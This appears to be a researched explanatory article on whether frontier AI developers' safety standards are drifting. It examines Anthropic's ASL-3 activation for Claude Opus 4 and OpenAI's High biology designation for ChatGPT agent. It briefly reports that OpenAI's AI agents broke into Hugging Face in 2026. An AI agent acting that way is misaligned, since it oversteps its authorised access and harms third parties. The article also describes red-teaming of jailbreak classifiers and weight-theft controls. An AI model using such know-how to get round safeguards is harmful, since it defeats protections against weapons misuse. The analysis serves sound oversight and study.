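# When AI developers tightened their safety standards: how far the episodes count against claims of drift

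## What does it mean to say that AI developers' safety standards are drifting?

In debates about AI companies, drift means a gradual lowering of safety standards through small steps that each seem reasonable, without anyone deciding to accept their combined effect. Critics accuse frontier developers of it, meaning companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable. In 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused four companies of "moving the goalposts" on promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Yet since 2025 some of the same companies have applied stricter safeguards before they were sure they needed them, or kept a finished model from general release. Whether these episodes count against the charge depends on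 which standards critics mean and in what sense they think those standards are falling.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI developers wrote most of the disputed standards for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt such policies, four more joined later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on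 its signatories. But these laws let the companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects. A developer can therefore change much of what the law requires of it by rewriting its framework.

Developers usually test a model, compare the result with a threshold, apply the matching safeguards, and then release the model or hold it back. For example, under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May of that year, Anthropic begins with a quick check of whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. The model qualifies if its performance on automated tests in risky domains corresponds to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the scale of training), or if six months of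 improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. Anthropic then tests a qualifying model comprehensively and compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

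A model that reaches this threshold needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) instead of the ordinary ASL-2. The deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the security safeguards must protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic may release the model once it has judged both sets of safeguards adequate and has run a further test to confirm that the model does not need the next level up. If Anthropic cannot put the safeguards in place immediately, it must promptly use interim measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

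Under this policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having passed the ASL-3 threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic can therefore apply ASL-3 without first proving that the model is dangerous. This rule allows precautionary escalation, which means adopting a stricter safeguard or withholding a model before anyone has established that the danger calls for it.

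OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Critical capability means an unprecedented kind of threat, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A model at this level requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI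 leaders, recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A developer can lower its safety standards in several ways. It can raise the threshold that triggers safeguards, so that fewer models reach it. It can weaken the safeguards themselves. It can also interpret its test results more leniently. This last change is the hardest for outsiders to detect because the written standard stays the same.

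The documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the latter alone. The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

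### Normalization of deviance and drift into failure

Much of the talk of drift draws on two ideas from the study of accidents. One is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. She developed it while studying NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls that she had expected to find misconduct, but the apparent violations turned out to comply fully with NASA's rules. When a part behaved worse than predicted, engineers flagged it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next mission came home safely, that decision became a precedent for the next one. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Officials signed and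 recorded formal waivers for exceptions to the rules. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings did not register. Some were mixed, because a clean flight followed a bad one. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Others came so often that they looked like the machine working as expected.

Drift into failure is a broader idea that includes normalization of deviance. In *Drifting into failure*, the safety researcher Dekker (2013) describes "a slow, incremental decline into bad judgment" by organisations that take past results as a guarantee of future success. The book names five features: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, technology that resists control, and a contribution from the structures meant to keep risk down. Competition drives the decline. A manager learns quickly whether a decision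 saved time or money but has much more trouble finding out how much safety the organisation gave up, so the manager keeps seeing evidence that the system can run more efficiently at little risk. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it. Boards, regulators and review committees may not help, because the many procedures around a risky technology can make its condition harder to see.

These ideas have been applied to AI only recently and only in part. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger that uses Vaughan's concept by name. As quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let the unreliable output of language models take consequential actions, and over time skip human oversight because "it worked last time". His argument is about the security of products built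 on AI models, not about safety frameworks. Critics of the frameworks tend to cite competition instead. For example, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) attributes the loosening to pressure among companies and between the United States and China. This is close to Dekker's first feature, though the article does not use the theory.

Applying Vaughan's idea to frameworks takes some care. NASA's engineers were reinterpreting physical damage, whereas a frontier developer that changes its framework usually announces the new text and gives reasons. Such a change can be a deliberate decision, which is not what Vaughan was describing. But the shuttle waivers were also on record, so a published changelog does not rule out drift. It matters more whether anyone compares the newest version with the first, or only with the one just before it.

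The theory itself is also hard to test. Both authors wrote after a disaster had happened. In Dekker's account, organisations drift by succeeding, so an accident would count as evidence of drift, but a long run without accidents could not count against it. A critic who wants the charge of drift to be testable has to say what else would count against it.

### Three claims under one word

"AI safety standards are drifting" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would refute one of them may leave the others standing:

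- The universal claim: every safety standard at the frontier developers is falling.
- The net claim: some standards rise, but the falls outweigh them, so that standards are falling on balance.
- The practice claim: whatever the written rules require, what developers do from day to day is slipping away from it.

A single rising standard refutes the claim that all safety standards are falling, and such cases are easy to find. METR reviewed the same twelve companies' policies in March and December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each policy contained. Four elements appeared in more policies in December than in March, and none appeared in fewer.

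| Element of the policy | March 2025 (METR) | December 2025 (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Accountability measures | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

These counts are weak evidence for anything beyond that. They record whether a policy has a halting condition but not how demanding it is, so a company could weaken its condition and still be counted. The gains also came from xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere, which were catching up with what the leading developers' policies already contained. And the comparison ends before the rewrites of 2026. It still refutes the universal claim, but a careful critic doesn't need to make that claim.

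The net claim is harder to test because it requires weighing changes against each other. A new reporting duty and a dropped promise to pause, for example, should not count equally. The critic and the defender also need to agree on what to measure against. They could compare the developer's rules and safeguards with those it had two years ago. Or they could look at the safety margin, which is the difference between the strength of the safeguards in place and the strength that the models' capabilities require. These measures can move in opposite directions. If a company makes its protections twice as hard to break while its models become able to do ten times the damage, its standards have risen by the first measure and quite possibly fallen by the second.

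A fair tally would count against the claim of net drift if the tightenings outweighed the loosenings, especially in the rules that guard against the worst harms. If the critic means that the safety margin is shrinking, the evidence against that would be a finding that outside testers had as much trouble defeating the safeguards on each new generation of models as on the last, even though the models could do more. One episode of caution is only weak evidence against this claim, since anyone who holds it already expects some standards to rise.

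The practice claim is tested by comparing what a developer does with the text of its framework. Evidence against the claim would be a record, preferably kept by outsiders, of a developer running its tests on time, applying its thresholds as written, and holding models back when its own rules required it. Such records are scarce. A watchdog called the Midas Project tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and violations of them, but much of what outsiders know comes from the companies.

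Some of that self-reporting is candid. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the rules. The company reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. The remedy is more interesting, because the new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months, on the grounds that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing.

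That may well have been sensible. But a developer that relaxes a rule to match what it can actually do brings its practice back into line with the text by weakening the text, so the same change can count against the practice claim and in favour of the net claim. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, defends this kind of trade, concluding that it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company will not follow in practice. This is a reasonable view about honesty, but a defender who points to a company's perfect compliance with a rule it has just loosened has answered only the practice claim.

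### Ways of raising a bar

The episodes that defenders cite against drift are also of different kinds, and they bear on different claims.

The simplest form of tightening is to move a model into a stricter tier that the developer's framework already contains, as Anthropic did when it placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. This creates no new standard. If the framework already requires the stricter tier when the developer cannot rule a danger out, applying it fulfils an existing commitment, and the episode is better evidence about practice than about where standards in general are heading.

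Writing a stricter rule, by contrast, changes the standard itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the authority to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. For the net claim, that counts as a rise in standards. But a company gives up little on the day it writes a new rule, and it can remove the rule in the next version. How much the rule counts as evidence depends on what the company does when the rule first conflicts with its plans.

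A developer can also withhold or delay a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. The company immediately gives up customers and revenue by doing this. A hold is precautionary only if the developer was uncertain how dangerous the model was, because the developer's framework already requires it to hold back a model that has plainly crossed a threshold.

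The remaining kind of tightening follows an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Over the following weeks, it required stronger isolation for such work and extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the runs it covers.

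These measures are substantial but reactive. Precaution means giving something up while the danger is still in doubt, and a break-in removes most of that doubt. The response also does little to distinguish a careful company from a drifting one, because both have good reason to tighten their standards after a public failure. In statistical terms, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other) stays close to one. NASA overhauled its procedures after Challenger, and Vaughan found the same pattern behind the loss of Columbia seventeen years later.

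A single episode can involve both precaution and reaction. The same OpenAI announcement gives a second reason for slowing down, which is preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack. On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra may have that level of capability and began monitoring all of the model's work with tools. That step was precautionary because the capability was unconfirmed. The pause in the research clusters was a reaction to the break-in. But OpenAI also stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, and it attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have done as much without the break-in.

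## What did Anthropic do when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4?

Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, was the first model Anthropic protected with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic began planning for this with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under ASL-2, but had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic expected a coming model to approach the threshold. It decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them, so that the protections would be ready in time and staff could start finding their faults.

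### What the tests on biological weapons showed

In the Claude 4 system card, its report on the new models' abilities and risks, Anthropic separates tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can rule one in. A low score on a rule-out test shows that the model lacks the ability, but a high score does not settle whether the model has it. Rule-in tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but they are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. Most of the tests were rule-out tests.

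The test closest to the wording of the threshold measured uplift, or how much better people perform with the model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, averaged 42%. Scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4. All the participants ran into critical failures.

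Anthropic had set 2.8 as the most uplift it would accept and 5 as the point of significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, which read literally ruled out the danger, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to do so. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.86, and the groups were too small to distinguish between those two averages.

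The other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to acquire a weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Rules out below 0.50, rules in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rules out below 0.50, rules in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

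In the two virology tasks, the model worked alone with software tools to design the steps and laboratory protocols for obtaining a virus. Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one of them. Deloitte specialists who questioned it for three days reported that it substantially increased risk at certain steps toward a weapon. They also reported that it made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On the weapons questions, however, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them.

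The case for leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 is weaker than the uplift trial suggests. Both of its virology scores were above 0.50, in the middle range where Anthropic's criteria called for additional evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the upper threshold, but ruling out a danger depends on the lower one. The trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one released. In the decision's favor, Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly behind Opus 4, and its uplift of 1.70 was well below 2.8. The decision is defensible, but it shows that an ambiguous score did not automatically put a model in the stricter tier. Anthropic later kept Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 with a score of 0.76 on the first virology task, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

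### How much of the decision was precaution

Anthropic described the step as precautionary, writing in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. That is accurate but understates the rule. Once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The system card lists ASL-3 as the standard "required" for Opus 4.

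Most of the caution was in the rule that Anthropic had written earlier and followed in May 2025, so the episode counts mainly against the claim that practice has drifted.

Anthropic did go beyond the rule in how it read the uplift trial and in starting to build the protections one model early. A company looking for a reason to keep the weaker safeguards could have pointed out that 2.53 is less than 2.8 and that all the participants had hit critical failures. The early start is harder to interpret, because it was careful but also helped Anthropic commercially, as the best way to release on time. If Opus 4 had turned out to need ASL-3 and the safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required Anthropic to use equally strong interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's responses, or to withdraw the model.

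Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By February 2026, it had instead extended the ASL-3 requirement to any model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, and it was applying the standard to Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

### The safeguards and their limits

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing prohibited uses, permissible uses that come close to the danger, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. The classifiers run while Claude Opus 4 is answering, so they can stop a response before the user gets it.

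The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that reliably gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. Anthropic reasoned that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a trick that worked once would not be much use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes several measures for catching such jailbreaks when the classifiers miss them:

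- Slower and more powerful classifiers search past traffic for signs of a jailbreak. They cannot intervene in time to stop an answer.
- A bug bounty pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Anthropic can retrain the classifiers on variations of a newly discovered attack.

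For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so copying them out at a limited speed would take a long time, and unusual traffic could reveal the theft. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary but expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% range anticipated in the policy.

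These protections leave a good deal uncovered. The threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at launch the classifiers covered only biological ones. The measures do not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic was less sure of its protection against an attacker who gets a complete plan in one short session and carries it out without further help. The security standard excludes attacks by state programs that target Anthropic specifically, a handful of non-state groups with comparable resources, and some of the company's own staff.

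Anthropic also lets some customers use the models without the classifiers. It vets them and limits the exemptions to organisations with a legitimate need, such as biological research. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to serve the models without classifiers to any appropriately authorised user on the US government's secret networks.

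Whether Anthropic met its standard depends largely on how strictly one reads the requirement that the safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. In its safeguards report, it acknowledged a stricter reading, under which it would have to guard against every path, but rejected that reading as disproportionate. Few security standards could meet the stricter requirement. Still, Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had complied, although it did publish its reasoning.

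### How well the classifiers worked

Before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic researchers published the first Constitutional Classifiers study, for which they invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. According to Anthropic, participants spent a total of more than 3,000 hours on this. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer most of the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded one.

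The defence did less well in a later public challenge, in which Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. On average, the answers they extracted contained about 69% as much of the relevant detail as those of a model without safeguards. They could probably have got more, since most of them moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

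Anthropic then ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release:

| Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 25 harmful biology questions, altered with many known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Attacks from earlier bounty testing that had drawn out detailed answers | 98.3% |
| Questions from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical virology | 72.3% |
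| WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

Low figures are to be expected on the last two benchmarks, because they leave out the most dangerous questions and a well-targeted classifier should let many of the others through. The second figure is the most informative because it allows a comparison with the classifiers that had withstood the 3,000 hours of attack. Those blocked 93.1% of the same material, so the new version was better by this measure.

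In the two large exercises, however, people attacked classifiers that were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed and that it had allowed to block more harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than those exercises implied. The automated tests did cover the new classifiers, but they relied on attacks that Anthropic already knew about. The research group FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. Anthropic's own bounty and other testing had also found several working methods before the release, and the company said it had effective fixes for all of them.

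Fixing vulnerabilities quickly is therefore as important for Anthropic as keeping them rare. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and tested it on later ones, and the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that a highly effective jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That is a large improvement on a time when such methods were easy to find and use, but a patient attacker would still have many opportunities over a project lasting months.

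The safeguards also block some harmless requests. In the same experiment, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. These questions are much closer to the forbidden subject than ordinary requests are, and Anthropic expected mistakes to affect only a narrow range of real requests. It called the extra computing the classifiers need "moderate".

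Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help someone plan how to acquire an infectious virus. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups. One group had the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a guarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with the internet, while those with the unguarded model did significantly better than either group. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers worse. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

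Over the following months Anthropic strengthened some of these measures and relaxed others. It raised the top bounty to $45,000, and since May 2025 more than 100 testers have been active in an average month. In November 2025 it stopped exempting whole large organisations and began approving individual employees instead. It also gave less priority to searching past traffic for jailbreaks, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. It repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and generally held a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes. For the later model Claude Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests than before, accepting that they would also block more harmless ones.

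### The change to the security standard eight days before launch

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which had been in force for six weeks, with version 2.2. The new version narrowed the set of insiders against whom ASL-3 security must protect the model weights. Anthropic must now guard only against "basic" insiders, those without access to "systems that process model weights". The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time.

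Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change the day after the launch. He pointed out that outsiders do not know what share of Anthropic's employees have this kind of access. If it includes everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, the share could be high. This would also weaken protection against outside criminals, whom the standard still covers, because hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. He also thought ASL-3 security was too weak for the more powerful models it would have to protect, since it has to last until a model reaches the next level.

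Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would lower its security standard in the last days before the launch if its security already met the old one. One possible answer is that Anthropic already knew it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached the threshold, and was out of compliance until it changed the text. He also offered innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard briefly with measures that were too expensive to keep up. He did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself, and he judged that rival models about as likely to be over the threshold had much worse protections. His main complaint was that outsiders had to take the company's compliance on trust.

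Anthropic called the change minor. The threshold concerns the risk that amateurs will make weapons with a model's help, and Anthropic argued that stolen weights account for little of that risk. Under the new policy, the company still promises robust controls on basic insiders, and in its launch announcement it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated ones. It also listed the new version publicly and posted a copy with the changes marked.

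Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy and joined the company full-time in January 2025, later said that people had been confused about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not require stopping sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets it even without the limits on outbound data. His account is consistent with the company having lowered the standard to a level it could reach by the launch date, but it does not show that Anthropic ever broke the old rule.

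Whatever the explanation, Anthropic loosened part of the ASL-3 standard just before first applying it. The move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 was still a much larger tightening. But anyone who counts the launch as a tightening should measure it against version 2.2, because Opus 4 received weaker security than the previous version had required.

### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article Obsolete published on the day of the launch, argued that the company had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4.

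A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define the next set in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy does define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and that the current policy did not set these out. Obsolete had also criticised Anthropic for failing to flag the change, but later issued a correction noting that Anthropic discusses it in the marked-up document on its website.

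Both sides are partly right. Version 2.2 sets the ASL-4 trigger for weapons as a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program, but it includes only a plan to add more information about the safeguards later. Anthropic did test Opus 4 against the higher threshold, and an outside expert spent two days questioning the model. But Anthropic described its work on these dangers as "still preliminary", and one of the tests, on creative biology, had no clear passing score. Anthropic treated a result similar to Sonnet 3.7's on that test as weak evidence of safety and declined to rely on it heavily. Like the critics who worry about drift, it was concerned that comparing each model with the last one can have a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

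The original promise was meant to make Anthropic settle the next set of safeguards before it had a finished model waiting for release. The later policy postponed that work, requiring Anthropic to specify the safeguards only before it trained or deployed a model that reached the higher threshold. This did loosen the commitment, but Anthropic made the change seven months before Opus 4, and nothing suggests that Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

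### What the policy made Anthropic do

Karnofsky's account is also the best inside evidence that the policy affected the company's behaviour. He wrote it in February 2026 to defend version 3.0, a rewrite he had led, so he had an interest in criticising the old policy, which makes his praise for parts of it more credible. He believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects as it did. The researchers who developed Constitutional Classifiers prioritised them largely because the policy created pressure for such protection.

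Much of the work was coordinating people who had different managers and priorities and did not all agree on what was dangerous. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap enough to run. Others had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide who should get exemptions and make sure that partner companies offering Claude used the same protections. Karnofsky thinks the project would probably have stalled if the company had not publicly committed to the goal. Publishing the safeguards report had a similar effect. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next report.

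Karnofsky is less sure that the results were worth the effort. Strong protection on a narrow set of subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on a wider one. On security, the policy led Anthropic to hire more people and focus on protecting the model weights, especially by limiting outbound data. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

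He attributes the success to the jailbreak goal being ambitious but achievable. He thought the goals attached to higher thresholds were unachievable and put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If he is right, the Opus 4 episode shows what a developer will do when its rule is demanding but feasible to follow. It is weak evidence of what the same developer would do if compliance meant stopping work on new models.

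### What later laboratory trials found

The May 2025 tests measured written plans and answers, which are only part of making a weapon. Three weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests capture the real danger of amateurs developing bioweapons. Some experts believe the main barrier for amateurs is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working in a laboratory.

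Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. In February 2026 it reported that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The largest published trial of this kind, which included Opus 4, appeared the same month. It may not be the trial Anthropic supported, because six days later Karnofsky described the results of that trial as still forthcoming.

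For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

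Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to rule out chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this too could have been chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

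The trial does not establish that Opus 4 was safe. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people better at using the models might have got more out of them. But the trial does undermine the assumption that good results on computer-based tests carry over to the laboratory. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

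Nine months after the launch, Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said that with the protections in place, its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Karnofsky wrote at about the same time that the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high but still could not make a good case that it was low.

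## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk, and did others act alike?

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The product can research a question over many steps, operate a web browser, run code and draw on a user's email and files. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first system it had released at that level. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for High capability, but had chosen a precautionary approach.

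OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk because its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of the threshold and the agent was a little better. It argued that gains that might look minor individually could together take a model over the threshold. Vaughan found the opposite pattern at NASA, where each accepted anomaly became a precedent for accepting the next.

A month before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, its executives had said that they expected coming models to reach that level soon (Fortune, 2025). Still, OpenAI presented the step as a choice, whereas Anthropic's policy had required ASL-3 once the company could not rule the danger out. The OpenAI decision is therefore slightly better evidence of what a company will do when its rules give it some discretion.

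### How little the scores had changed since o3

The obvious comparison is o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 without treating it as High. For many of the biology tests, OpenAI used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which do not refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with earlier models | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | Agent and o3 both above 20% at every stage | No comparison given |
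| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Agent no higher than earlier models | All above the human average of 40% |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | Agent highest | All below the expert median of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No clear lead reported | All above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts, but none above the experts' consensus score of 80% |
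| World-Class Biology (10 selected questions) | Agent 4 right, o3 1.5 on average | No comparison given |

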